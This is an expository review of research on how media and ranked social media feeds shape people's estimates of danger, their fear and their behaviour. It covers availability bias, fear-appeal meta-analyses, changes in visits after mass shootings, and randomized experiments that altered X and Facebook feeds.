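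In one of their tests, Tversky and Kahneman played people recorded lists of 39 names. Each list had 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. One group of listeners wrote down all the names they could remember, averaging 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the others. Another 99 listeners judged whether their list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

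These listeners had heard the complete list, so any selection happened in their memory. They recalled about 65% of the famous names and 42% of the others, a selection weight of roughly 1.5. This weight would multiply the feed's. If the nurse is 1.5 times as likely to remember a violent report as a dull one, her combined weight is 30 instead of 20, and 23% of the events she can remember are violent. This is only an illustration, because the experiment tested recall of names.

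The spacing of reports may matter too. Tversky and Kahneman cite experiments in which people judged a repeated item more frequent when its repetitions were further apart. Reading one robbery report each morning for a week might therefore make robbery seem more common than reading seven in one evening.

Trying harder to be accurate doesn't seem to help much. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people said first place was more common for most of them, because it is easier to think of words that start with a given letter than words that have it third. Offering money for accurate answers made no difference.

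### Judging what kills people

Lichtenstein and colleagues looked for the same shortcut in people's beliefs about causes of death. They showed 106 pairs of causes to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a group they considered unusually well informed. For each pair, participants said which cause killed more Americans and how many times more. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. On average, the students said accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes did.

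In another experiment, people estimated how many deaths each of 41 causes led to in a year. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told some of them that road accidents killed 50,000. This group estimated about 8,400 deaths from homicide and 2,100 from diabetes, when the real figures were 18,900 and 39,000. They underestimated both, but diabetes by much more, so they thought homicide killed four times as many people as diabetes when it killed about half as many. The common claim that people overestimate dramatic deaths is therefore true of this group only relative to other causes.

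It is hard to say how much of this came from the news. The Eugene paper reported 9.6 homicides for every suicide, about 12.5 times the true ratio, since suicides were more common. The estimates in the experiment came to 1.3 homicides for every suicide, 1.6 times the true ratio. People may have corrected for most of the skew in the news, or they may have known about suicides from other sources, such as family and neighbors. The causes that got the most coverage did tend to be the ones people overestimated most relative to the rest, with a correlation of almost 0.6. But dramatic deaths sell papers and are also easier to remember, so coverage and overestimation would probably be correlated to some extent even if nobody read the news.

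Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, checked whether the result holds up. He searched for studies that had repeated the work with at least half of the original causes of death and had also measured media coverage. He found two, one from Germany and one from Switzerland, and analyzed them with the original American data. For each country, he ranked the causes by actual deaths, media coverage, and people's estimates of deaths, then compared the rankings.

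In all three countries the media favored dramatic causes. On average, coverage moved a dramatic cause up by about a quarter of the ranking relative to an undramatic one, or ten places in a list of 41. People's estimates shifted it by only about one place, and the true shift could easily have been zero. Only the American data from the 1970s clearly showed the familiar bias toward dramatic causes in people's estimates. In all three countries, the number of cases people could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances predicted their estimates.

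This is strong evidence against the idea that people believe whatever the news shows most. It doesn't rule out the kind of error in the worked example, which rankings can't detect. A person could think homicide is ten times as common as it is and still rank it correctly among the other causes if she also overestimates the causes ranked near it. Pachur calls the ranking method conservative. The samples were also small, with 45 people in Germany and 85 in Switzerland.

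If people do rely mainly on their own circle, feeds may be harder to discount than newspapers. Pachur suggests that people might more readily discount a skewed sample when they know exactly where it came from. Readers know when a story comes from a newspaper, but the nurse's feed mixes news with posts from friends, and the system ranks both. If it ranks her friends' bad news above their good news, it will skew the examples she has most reason to trust.

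### Knowing that a sample is skewed

Selection neglect means treating what one has seen as a fair sample, without allowing for how it was chosen. Warning people about selection did not clearly make them more accurate when Lichtenstein and colleagues tried it. They gave 30 students a note explaining that publicity, vividness and personal memories distort judgments of how common different causes of death are, and asked them to avoid these biases. The students then judged 31 pairs of causes, most of which earlier participants had got badly wrong. The warned students were the most accurate group on 10 pairs, a new group without the warning on 12, and the earlier participants on 9.

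In a second attempt, the researchers made the task easier by showing people the earlier participants' mistaken answers to 19 pairs and asking for more accurate ones. Some people also got an explanation of the likely causes of the mistakes, with examples. On average, 53.8% of the people who got the explanation improved on the old answer, compared with 52.4% of those who did not.

These results look like selection neglect, but people who wanted to correct for the skew would have had trouble, because the warning said that the news exaggerates some dangers but not by how much. Like the reader in the table who knows only that the weight is above 1, they had to guess its value.

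The consumer researcher L. J. Shrum had more success explaining cultivation as a memory shortcut. In his account, heavy viewers remember many television scenes. When a survey asks how common violence is, these scenes come to mind quickly, and viewers rely on them without considering that they come from television. If so, the effect should weaken when people think about their sources. *The Effects of Television Consumption on Social Perceptions* (Shrum, Wyer and O'Guinn, 1998) tested this in two studies using priming, which means bringing something to mind before asking a question. Without priming, heavy viewers' beliefs were closer to the world of television than light viewers' were. Getting people to think about television first weakened that link.

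The result also suggests that television contributes to these beliefs. If heavy viewers thought the world was violent only because they lived on dangerous streets, reminding them of television should not have changed their answers. They seem to have been relying on what they had seen on television, and to have stopped when the reminder made them notice.

A reminder probably worked for Shrum's participants, when a warning failed for Lichtenstein's, because fiction is easier to correct for. A viewer who realizes that she is thinking of a detective series can disregard the example, since the murder never happened. The nurse can only give less weight to a true report of a robbery on her bus route, and she doesn't know how much less. If this is right, a notice that "this feed is personalized" would do little to correct her estimate of crime, though it might make her less sure of it.

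Some evidence also goes against Shrum's account. If it is correct, heavy viewers should be quicker to come up with examples. In his dissertation, Busselle (1997) found signs that people who thought of examples more easily gave higher estimates, but he found no relationship between how much television people watched and how easily they thought of examples. This supports the availability heuristic but leaves in doubt whether viewing makes examples easier to recall.

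### Estimating a danger and fearing it

Correcting the nurse's estimate to 1% might not make her less afraid, since first-order beliefs can change without fear changing, but surveys often fail to separate the two. Cöster and Shehata point out that researchers have used the phrase "fear of crime" both for estimates of how much violence there is in society and for people's fear of becoming victims themselves. Media may well raise those estimates without raising personal fear, because they mostly report on places the viewer never goes. People can judge their own street from daily experience, but they have hardly any experience of the country as a whole.

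Cuellar and Jung (2025), in *Mass Shootings, Community Mobility, and the Relocation of Economic Activity*, found that after 42 American mass shootings, people shifted their visits away from the area, more so where coverage was heavier. They may have stayed away because they thought another shooting was likely there or just because they couldn't face the place, and their behavior doesn't show which.

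### Violent drama and fear of crime over 25 survey years

Jamieson and Romer tried to measure belief and fear separately. Their coders counted sequences of violence in 475 hours of popular American evening dramas from 1972 to 2010. The rate fell from 6.5 an hour in 1972 to 1.4 in 1996, then rose to 3.7 by 2010. Jamieson and Romer measured fear by the share of Americans who told Gallup that there was somewhere within a mile of home where they would be afraid to walk alone at night, a question Gallup asked in 25 of those years. They measured belief by the share who thought there was more crime in their area than a year before.

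Two series that both decline for twenty years will be correlated even if they are unrelated. To avoid this, Jamieson and Romer fitted a smooth curve to each series and studied only how far each year lay above or below its curve. They then estimated the link between television violence and fear, holding constant the national violent crime rate and people's beliefs about local crime.

Each additional violent sequence per hour was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in the share of people who were afraid (0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.51 to 1.43), but not with any change in beliefs about crime. Those beliefs followed the real crime rate, and fear rose when people believed there was more crime. Jamieson and Romer conclude that drama can frighten people without persuading them that crime is more common. They suggest that viewers get absorbed in a story and share its characters'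 emotions, and that some of the fear remains even though they know the story is invented.

The link between television violence and fear, however, appears only after the controls are added. Without them, the correlation between the two series, with trends removed, was 0.22, which could easily be chance in 25 years of data. Years with unusually violent television tended to have slightly less real crime than the trend, so lower crime may have hidden television's effect on fear. But when a result depends on controls and there are only 25 data points, a couple of odd years can change it a lot. Gallup also didn't ask about local crime in four of those years, so the model had to estimate the missing values.

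The finding that beliefs did not change is weaker than it sounds, because the question was about how crime had changed over the past year. A person who had watched violent dramas for years and thought her neighborhood terribly dangerous could truthfully answer that crime had not increased. The question might detect a sudden shift in belief, but it would miss an estimate of crime that had been too high all along, which is what cultivation theory predicts.

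Comparing the same country across years has a major advantage over the surveys that Gerbner's critics attacked. The share of people who are poor or live in dangerous areas doesn't grow much from one year to the next, so differences between kinds of people can't easily explain the result. But the comparison can't show that the people who watched the dramas were the ones who became afraid. Jamieson and Romer also had no measure of how much crime was on the news each year.

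### Less crime news in Italy

A reform of Italian television comes closer to a real experiment. Mastrorocco and Minale (2018), in *News Media and Crime Perceptions*, used the country's switch from analogue to digital broadcasting, which happened region by region between 2008 and 2012. Six channels had dominated Italian television, and their news programs carried on average about twice as many crime stories as those of La7, the main independent channel. When a region switched, the number of free national channels rose from about seven to more than fifty within days. The six channels' share of viewing in the early evening, when most news airs, fell from 82% in June 2008 to 60% in June 2012.

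Worried people may choose to watch more crime news, but they didn't choose when their region switched to digital television. The date depended largely on the layout of transmitters built in the 1950s, and regions that switched early had similar crime and unemployment to those that switched late. Campania switched at the end of 2009, while neighboring Calabria kept its old signal until 2012. If concern about crime fell in Campania between the national surveys of 2009 and 2010, but didn't fall in Calabria, the new channels are a likely cause. Mastrorocco and Minale made this kind of comparison across nearly all of Italy's regions.

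They measured whether people named crime as one of the country's three most important problems, and 57% did. In the population as a whole, the drop was too small to distinguish from zero. It was 4.6 percentage points among people aged 50 to 65 and 5.2 among those over 65, while younger people showed almost no change. There was good reason to expect a difference by age, since older Italians watched more television and used other sources less.

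Several checks support this result. The effect grew from about nothing in the first five months to 4 points after more than a year, as expected of a gradual process. Concern did not fall in the year before a region switched. People over 50 who never watched television showed no clear drop, and neither crime nor unemployment changed significantly with the switch. Local governments also spent less on police afterwards, which might mean that politicians had noticed the fall in concern.

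This is good evidence that changing what people watch can change how much they worry about crime as a public issue. It is less clear that seeing less crime news caused the change, because most people did not move to calmer news. About 95% of viewing on the new digital channels went to ones that broadcast no news, so viewers saw more films and series and fewer stories about taxes, strikes and ministers as well as crime. Mastrorocco and Minale did check whether people had simply lost interest in politics and found that this didn't explain the result.

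Naming crime as a national problem is also different from estimating risk or feeling afraid. A man of 70 might stop naming it because he now thinks burglary is rarer, because he feels safer at home, or because he has heard less about it and something else comes to mind first. The last reason is the availability heuristic again, applied to problems instead of events, and it would lower his concern without changing how many burglaries he thinks there are.

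The American result concerns fictional violence and fear, and the Italian one concerns news and political priorities. Both can be right, because viewers may be frightened by a detective series without treating it as a source of facts, while news affects what they think the government should deal with. But neither study collected estimates that could be compared with the 16.8% in the nurse's feed. To find out whether a feed like hers changes estimates, fear or both, researchers would need to randomly assign people different selection weights, then ask each person how common they think violence is and, separately, how safe they feel on the way home.

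## From fear to behavior: what fear appeals do

A person who feels unsafe on the way home may take a taxi, buy an alarm, stop reading the news, or do nothing. Most of what researchers know about that choice comes from health education, where campaigners have long tried to frighten people into quitting smoking or getting vaccinated. A fear appeal is a message that presents a threat to move people to act, usually with a recommended response. A typical example is a poster showing a diseased lung and the number of a quit line. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favors fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, an American prevention group, thinks they don't work.

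### Two models of what frightened people do

The psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory in 1975. *Personal protective behaviors in response to COVID-19* describes it as two appraisals that begin once somebody learns of a threat. In the threat appraisal, people judge how likely the threat is to affect them and how bad it would be, and they feel some fear. In the coping appraisal, they judge whether the recommended response works (response efficacy), whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy), and what they would have to give up to do it. "Efficacy" on its own refers to the first two of these judgments together.

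Rogers revised the theory in 1983 and, according to *Effectiveness of Protection Motivation Theory*, added the costs of acting and the rewards of not acting. A smoker enjoys cigarettes, and that enjoyment counts against quitting however bad the threat looks. In rough form, the revised theory is:

threat appraisal = likelihood + severity − rewards of carrying on as before

coping appraisal = response efficacy + self-efficacy − costs of the response

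Nobody measures these things in common units, so the formulas show only whether each one raises or lowers its total. When both totals are high, people intend to protect themselves, and that intention makes them more likely to do so.

The communication scholar Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model in 1992, partly to explain why fear appeals so often fail. In her model, people consider the threat first, and if it seems small, they ignore the message without considering the remedy. If the threat seems serious, they become afraid and consider whether they can do anything about it. If they think they can, they try to reduce the danger, which Witte called danger control. Otherwise, they try to reduce their fear by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or rejecting the message, which she called fear control.

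Suppose the nurse finds a leaflet about burglary in her mailbox, and it recommends a window lock. Witte's model gives these predictions:

| | She thinks a lock works and she could fit one | She thinks a lock is useless, or her landlord forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins on her street this month | She is afraid and fits a lock | She is afraid, decides the leaflet exaggerates, and throws it away |
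| One break-in last year, across the river | She isn't worried and forgets the leaflet | She isn't worried and forgets the leaflet |

Only one of the four cases ends with a lock on the window. A survey that counted locks would group the frightened nurse who threw the leaflet away with the nurse who never worried, even though the frightened nurse has a real problem and has stopped paying attention to it.

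### How well fear appeals work

Researchers usually report the effect of a fear appeal as d, the difference in average outcome between people who saw the frightening message and a comparison group, divided by the standard deviation. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people and found an average d of 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behavior combined (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). With an effect of that size, a random person who saw the fear appeal would be closer to its recommendation than a random person from the comparison group about 58% of the time.

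The effect was 0.43 when the message included an efficacy statement, which says that the response works or that the reader can manage it, and 0.21 when it didn't. Suppose that 30 of every 100 households on the nurse's street would have fitted a lock without the leaflet, and that people's inclination to fit one follows a bell curve. An effect of 0.21 would raise the number to about 38, and an effect of 0.43 would raise it to about 46.

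Witte and Allen's earlier *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) similarly found that strong fear combined with high efficacy changed behavior the most, while strong fear with low efficacy led to the most defensive reactions. Converted to d, the effect of stronger efficacy statements on behavior was about a quarter of a standard deviation.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals worked better for things people do once, such as getting a vaccination (0.43), than for things they have to keep doing, such as exercising (0.21). Buying a lock is a one-time action, while watching one's back on every walk home is a repeated one. They found no clear benefit from raising fear beyond a moderate level. In 21 samples comparing very frightening messages with moderately frightening ones, the difference was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24 that leaves room for a modest effect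 in either direction.

The messages were much better at frightening people than at changing their behavior. In the 71 samples where researchers asked people how afraid they were, the fear appeal raised fear by a full standard deviation. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* offers a reason from the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues, who doubt that emotions directly cause much behavior and think they mostly help people learn from what they have just done. A driver who scares herself by overtaking on a bend makes a rule not to do it again. Someone frightened by a leaflet has done nothing to learn from, so it is less obvious what the fear should lead her to do.

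### Does fear work without efficacy?

Most fear-appeal experiments vary only how frightening the message is. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, argued that such experiments can't test a theory about how threat and efficacy combine. They analyzed the six experiments they found that varied the two independently and measured behavior. Each factor changed behavior only when the other was high, with an effect size of 0.31 for threat and 0.71 for efficacy. They concluded that nobody should use threatening messages without pilot studies showing that the campaign also raises efficacy.

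The pooled data seem to contradict them. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that the average effect was still positive in the 154 samples where the message contained no efficacy statement, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.29. They also looked for circumstances in which fear appeals backfire and found none.

But readers may already have beliefs about efficacy when a message doesn't mention it. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung already knows that quitting would help and has some idea of whether he could manage it. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) quotes Witte and Allen as saying that people without efficacy information fall back on past experience and prior beliefs. The 0.21 is therefore probably an average over people who already had a remedy in mind and people who didn't. It shows that a fear appeal can work without an efficacy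 statement, but Peters and colleagues' claim was about efficacy itself.

Results of single experiments in Tannenbaum's collection can be far from the average, and the pattern that Peters and colleagues describe appears in only some of them. In an experiment by Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella, with nearly 280 people in each comparison, the threat had an effect of 0.81 with an efficacy statement and −0.01 without one. Another experiment urged people with bulimia to seek help. The threat moved them toward seeking help when the message said that asking would be easy (1.40) and away from it when the message said that asking would be hard (−0.60), though each comparison had only 22 people. In a 1987 exercise study, the threat worked slightly better with no efficacy message (1.42) than with both kinds (1.22).

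Bigsby and Albarracín pooled 158 comparisons, with 19,736 people, to try to settle which kind of efficacy matters. The average effect on intentions and behavior was 0.31. Messages that said the response works had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that left this out. Telling people they were capable of the response made no detectable difference. This conflicts with *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, a 2014 review by Ruiter, Peters, Kok and a colleague, which concluded that self-efficacy was especially important. The question is still open because only one of the 84 manuscripts Bigsby and Albarracín used had varied self-efficacy by itself. Their results are also not independent of the 2015 analysis, since Albarracín worked on both and all but 15 of the comparisons came from the older collection.

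The two camps nearly agree on the effect of adding efficacy information to an already frightening message. Across 19 comparisons in which researchers had either added this information or left it out, Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of 0.79, close to the 0.71 that Peters and colleagues had found. Adding a good remedy to a frightening message seems to have a larger effect than making a calm message frightening.

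*Change of risk behaviour in young people* reports that Kok and his colleagues later applied the same objection to the frightening pictures on cigarette packets, and that critics quickly accused them of a one-sided reading of the literature.

Neither camp has much evidence about lasting behavior. In about four-fifths of Tannenbaum's samples, researchers measured the outcome on the same day that people saw the message. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, 42 of them from 2020 to 2024. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions and led people to look for information and talk to others. Only one study checked whether people got vaccinated. It compared flipcharts about tetanus with and without a fear appeal and found no difference in uptake.

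### A frightening feed is not a fear appeal

Someone wrote the burglary leaflet to get the nurse to fit a lock. It explains how, and she reads it once. A feed full of burglary reports may frighten her just as much, but no one wrote the reports to make her do anything, they seldom recommend a response, and she will see more of them tomorrow. The experiments therefore can't directly show what such a feed does. Even the messages without efficacy statements recommended something, and researchers measured success by whether people did it.

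Witte's model still predicts how the nurse will react. Reports from her own street make the threat seem both likely and serious, but they don't mention a remedy, so her reaction depends on what she already believes. If she thinks locks work, she may buy one. If she thinks nothing stops a determined burglar, she will try to control her fear, perhaps by telling herself that the posts are exaggerated or by scrolling past them. A ranking system that learned from her scrolling would then show her fewer of them.

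The feed's lack of an ending also matters. In the leaflet, fitting the lock deals with the problem. On the feed, burglary reports keep coming after she has fitted it, with no sign that her own risk has fallen. She might decide that the lock isn't enough, or she might stop paying attention. Three of the experiments in Tannenbaum's collection compared single and repeated exposure to a fear appeal, and repeated exposure gave a worse result in all three. In one of them, the effect fell from 0.22 after one exposure to 0.06 after two and −0.10 after three. That study had only about 30 people per comparison, and the others had no more than 60, so this may well be chance. None of the experiments tested anything close to a feed's several reports a day for a year.

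A feed can also create a fear appeal that nobody wrote. If an advertisement for a burglar alarm appears just below a neighbor's report of a burglary, the nurse sees both parts of a fear appeal, the threat and the remedy, though the advertiser may not know which post came before. The advertisement also claims that the alarm works, and Bigsby and Albarracín found this kind of claim to be the most useful part of a fear appeal.

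### Checking the app as protection

The remedy could also be the app itself. Suppose the nurse sees a button below the burglary report to turn on alerts for her street, or her assistant offers to watch the crime reports for her. Under protection motivation theory, she would find this hard to refuse because it sounds helpful, anyone can do it, and it is free, while the window lock costs money and means arguing with her landlord.

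Checking protects her from some dangers but not others. An alert about a robbery at her bus stop ten minutes ago is useful because she can walk to the next stop, but a report of last night's burglary does nothing to keep burglars out of her apartment. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists seeking information among the danger-control responses, which makes sense for a vaccine because someone who reads about it may go and get it. When there is nothing further to do, looking for information can only change how she feels, so it belongs with fear control even though it seems responsible.

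This suggests a loop. A report worries the nurse, so she checks the app, finds nothing new about her street, and feels better. The relief makes her more likely to check the next time she is worried. While checking, she also sees reports from other streets, which give her something new to worry about.

The strength of the loop would depend on what she sees when she checks. If 16.8% of the items in her feed concern violence and she reads ten at a time, about 84% of her checks will include at least one violent report. In a fair sample, where the share is 1%, fewer than 10% would. An assistant that answered only her question could break the loop, because "no reports on your street tonight" would calm her without showing her anything else, though she might also learn to ask every night.

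This is a prediction from the two models, and the evidence for it is partial. The vaccination studies support the first step, that fear leads people to look for information. The New Jersey schoolchildren who began with more fear later watched more television, and Swedes who thought crime was rising turned more to alternative news. Both findings fit a loop, but interest in the subject could also explain them. Neither shows that checking brings relief, or that relief brings people back. The topics named in Bigsby and Albarracín's collection range from dental hygiene to cancer and don't include checking the news or following crime alerts. Most people who asked Grok to explain or verify a post did so only once, which counts slightly against the prediction.

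Neighborhood crime apps, which alert users to incidents nearby, would be a good place to test whether worry and checking form a loop. A researcher could randomly switch alerts on for half of a group of users, ask everyone how worried they are before and after each check, and record how soon they check again. If worry fell after each check but people returned sooner and sooner, the loop would be real. If they checked a few times, saw that little was happening and lost interest, the app would have informed them without doing harm.

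### Where people went after mass shootings

The best measurements here of behavior outside the laboratory come from Cuellar and Jung's study of 42 American mass shootings between 2018 and 2022. They used cellphone location data to count weekly visits to about 153,000 shops, restaurants, schools and other places within five miles of a shooting, from ten weeks before it to twenty weeks after. They excluded shootings that involved robbery, gang violence or domestic violence, so that people nearby could not have anticipated the ones they studied.

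By the fifth week, visits to the half of places nearest the shooting had fallen by about six a week per place. Visits to the farther half began to rise in the sixth week and stayed above their earlier level for more than three months. By week 17, the difference between near and far was about eight visits a week. Each relocated visit counts twice in that difference, as a loss nearby and a gain farther away, so it could mean that four visits per place had moved.

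Cuellar and Jung describe the nearby drop of six visits a week as 30%, because the median place had 20 visits a week. This probably overstates the drop, since a few very busy places pull the average well above the median, and six visits would be a smaller share of that average.

The pattern fits protection motivation theory fairly well, especially its claim that people are less likely to take precautions that are difficult or inconvenient. Visits shifted more for places with easy substitutes, such as gas stations and restaurants, although the difference was not statistically significant. Visits to daycare centers, which parents can't easily replace, did not change significantly. People avoided the site of a shooting when it was easy to do so, even though, as Cuellar and Jung point out, the chance of another mass shooting there is close to zero, so avoiding it offers almost no protection.

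To test whether heavier news coverage changed people's visits more, Cuellar and Jung counted the online articles that appeared within a week of each shooting and compared the more heavily covered half with the rest. Visits shifted more after the heavily covered shootings. But journalists presumably write more about shootings that kill more people, and a deadlier shooting would keep people away even if they heard about it only from neighbors. The count is also crude. For a shooting at a Chicago hospital, the search terms were "Chicago shooting" and "Illinois shooting", which would pick up articles about other shootings too. The result is consistent with coverage spreading fear, but it doesn't separate the effect of coverage from the effect of the shooting's severity.

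Visits also shifted more in counties that had few homicides beforehand. Gerbner's idea of resonance would suggest the opposite, since the news matches what people in violent places see around them. Cuellar and Jung explain the result by habituation, saying that people who live with violence react less to one more case. Both ideas could be right, because resonance concerns slow changes in belief and this study concerns a sudden shock. Still, the result suggests that a frightening feed might change habits most among people in safe neighborhoods.

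It is less clear whether people stayed at home. In the statistical model, increases in visits farther away roughly offset the decreases nearby after the fifth week, which suggests that people went out as much as before but to different places. But the raw total of visits across the whole area was still below its earlier level after twenty weeks. Either way, the drop in nearby visits also harms other people. Cuellar and Jung cite an earlier study by Abel Brodeur and Hasin Yousaf, which found that counties with a mass shooting lost about 1.8% of their jobs and 1.3% of their businesses.

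### Are fearful people easier to control?

Gerbner thought the political effects of fear mattered more than its effects on shopping. He testified in 1981 that fearful people are more easily manipulated and may "accept and even welcome repression if it promises to relieve their insecurities" (quoted by Jamieson and Romer). This is very like a fear appeal, with television supplying the threat and a politician supplying the remedy.

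The experiments support part of this. Frightened people are more inclined to adopt a remedy they are offered, especially when the message says it works. Fear appeals also work best when they recommend a single action, and voting for a candidate who promises longer prison sentences is easy and done once.

Other results suggest the claim is too strong. Making an already frightening message more frightening brought no clear gain. People who saw no remedy they believed in sometimes rejected the message, which would work against anyone using fear to control them. The effect also varied a great deal by subject. Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of 0.55 for messages about cancer but only 0.06 for messages about the environment and society, the group of topics closest to politics.

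The experiments also leave Gerbner's main point untested. Researchers frightened people about a disease and then recommended a way to prevent it, which was usually good advice. Gerbner claimed that people who live in a general state of fear become dependent and easy to lead. To test that, a researcher would have to frighten people about crime over several months and then see whether they had become more willing to accept weak arguments or give up rights unrelated to crime.

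Jamieson and Romer's study didn't measure political attitudes, so it can't show whether fear changes them. The fall in police spending after the Italian television reform is slightly more relevant, since worried voters may have been getting the policing they asked for before the reform. But it doesn't show that anyone had been manipulating them, and people can want more police without wanting repression.

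## What experiments on ranked social media feeds found

Surveys have trouble separating a feed's effect on its users from the users' effect on their feed. An experiment can separate them if researchers randomly assign each person a ranking. Fearful and calm people are then equally likely to get each ranking, so a later difference between the groups comes from the ranking or from chance.

Since 2020, researchers have run several experiments of this kind on real feeds, mostly about politics. They measured how much posts angered people, how warmly people felt toward the other party, and which problems people wanted the government to deal with. These outcomes are closer to second-order beliefs than to estimates of how common something is.

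### What engagement ranking puts at the top

Experiments usually compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the two kinds of feed for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet, shown in random order.

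The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They also expressed more sadness (0.22), anxiety (0.23) and hostility toward the political side the reader opposed (0.24). Readers felt angrier after the ranked tweets (0.27) but also slightly happier (0.12). They felt worse about the other side (−0.17) and a little better about their own (0.08).

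Milli and colleagues also asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like these. Overall, people rated the ranked tweets very slightly higher than the chronological ones (0.06), but they rated the ranked political tweets lower (−0.18). Twitter's own tests had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. So a feed can keep people on a site longer while showing them political posts they say they want less.

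One remedy is to rank by what people say they want, which the researchers simulated by picking the ten tweets each user had rated highest. This feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility toward the user's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. A user with this feed would be calmer but would hear less from people who disagree. However, the simulation had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, and the ranking system had picked half of them.

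Ranking also changes whose posts people see. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recorded the first 100 posts in the chronological and ranked feeds of several hundred X users in the summer of 2023. News organizations supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the ranked one. Political activists' share rose from 22% to 27% with ranking, and entertainment accounts' share rose from 42% to 52%.

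But a chronological feed can be less reliable than a ranked one. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). On both platforms, these users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources than they would have with the usual ranking. On Facebook, they also saw uncivil language less often. The effect of ranking on what people see therefore depends on the platform, and probably on the year.

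### A week with more or less hostility

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the feeds people were actually using, whereas the users in Milli's study read tweets in a questionnaire. The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer in the summer of 2024. A browser extension intercepted each person's "For You" feed and sent it to a server, where a language model checked every political post for eight features, including animosity toward the other party, social distrust and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile.

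Two experiments each included a control group whose feed stayed the same. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the user's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Everyone had their normal feed for three days before the changes began, and the changes lasted seven days.

The day after their experiment ended, people rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen less hostility were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with three years or a little more of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States. Both intervals come close to zero, so the true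 effects could be much smaller. But two separately randomized experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as predicted, which would be unlikely to happen by chance.

The two treatments differed greatly in strength. Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, and before the changes began 10.6% of these, or about 17, were hostile. The first treatment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, leaving one or two a day, while the second raised it by 23%, adding about four. This amounts to dividing the selection weight of hostile posts by about 13 in the first treatment and multiplying it by only about 1.3 in the second. Yet the effects were about the same size. The intervals are wide enough that this could be due to chance, or a few extra hostile posts may matter more to someone who already sees 17 a day than the first few do. Doubling a selection weight therefore may not double the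 change in what people think.

The changes in mood seem to have been brief. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw less hostility reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more hostility reported increases of about the same size. The final survey, which asked how often people had felt various emotions while reading social media that week, showed no significant effect. A colder feeling toward the other party was still measurable a day later, but a difference in anger was not.

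When the researchers asked participants whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74% said they had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes that nobody had made. This makes it less likely that people gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. It also means that the nurse couldn't count on noticing if somebody adjusted her feed.

Removing hostile posts didn't clearly reduce use of the site. When the extension hid hostile posts, people liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group. When it added hostile posts, they liked 5.46%, compared with 4.48% in the corresponding control group. The differences in likes, visits and time spent were not statistically significant. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones.

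### Turning the whole algorithm on or off

Unlike Piccardi's team, which designed its own ranking, Gauthier and colleagues tested the one X was using. Their 2023 experiment lasted about seven weeks and included 4,965 active American users. X let users choose between the ranked feed and a chronological one, and 76% of participants used the ranked feed before the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it. About 85% said they mostly or always did.

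This created two experiments. In the first, some people who had been on the chronological feed switched to the ranked feed, while similar people stayed. In the second, some people on the ranked feed switched to the chronological feed, while others stayed.

Turning the algorithm on shifted people's political views in a conservative direction. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were 7.4 percentage points more common among those who switched. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, switching shifted views by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). It had no detectable effect on which party people identified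 with or how they felt about the two parties.

Turning the algorithm off changed the same index by only 0.02, slightly in the conservative direction, and that difference could easily have been chance. This half of the experiment had about three times as many participants as the other, so if switching the algorithm off had undone the effect of switching it on, the researchers would very likely have seen it.

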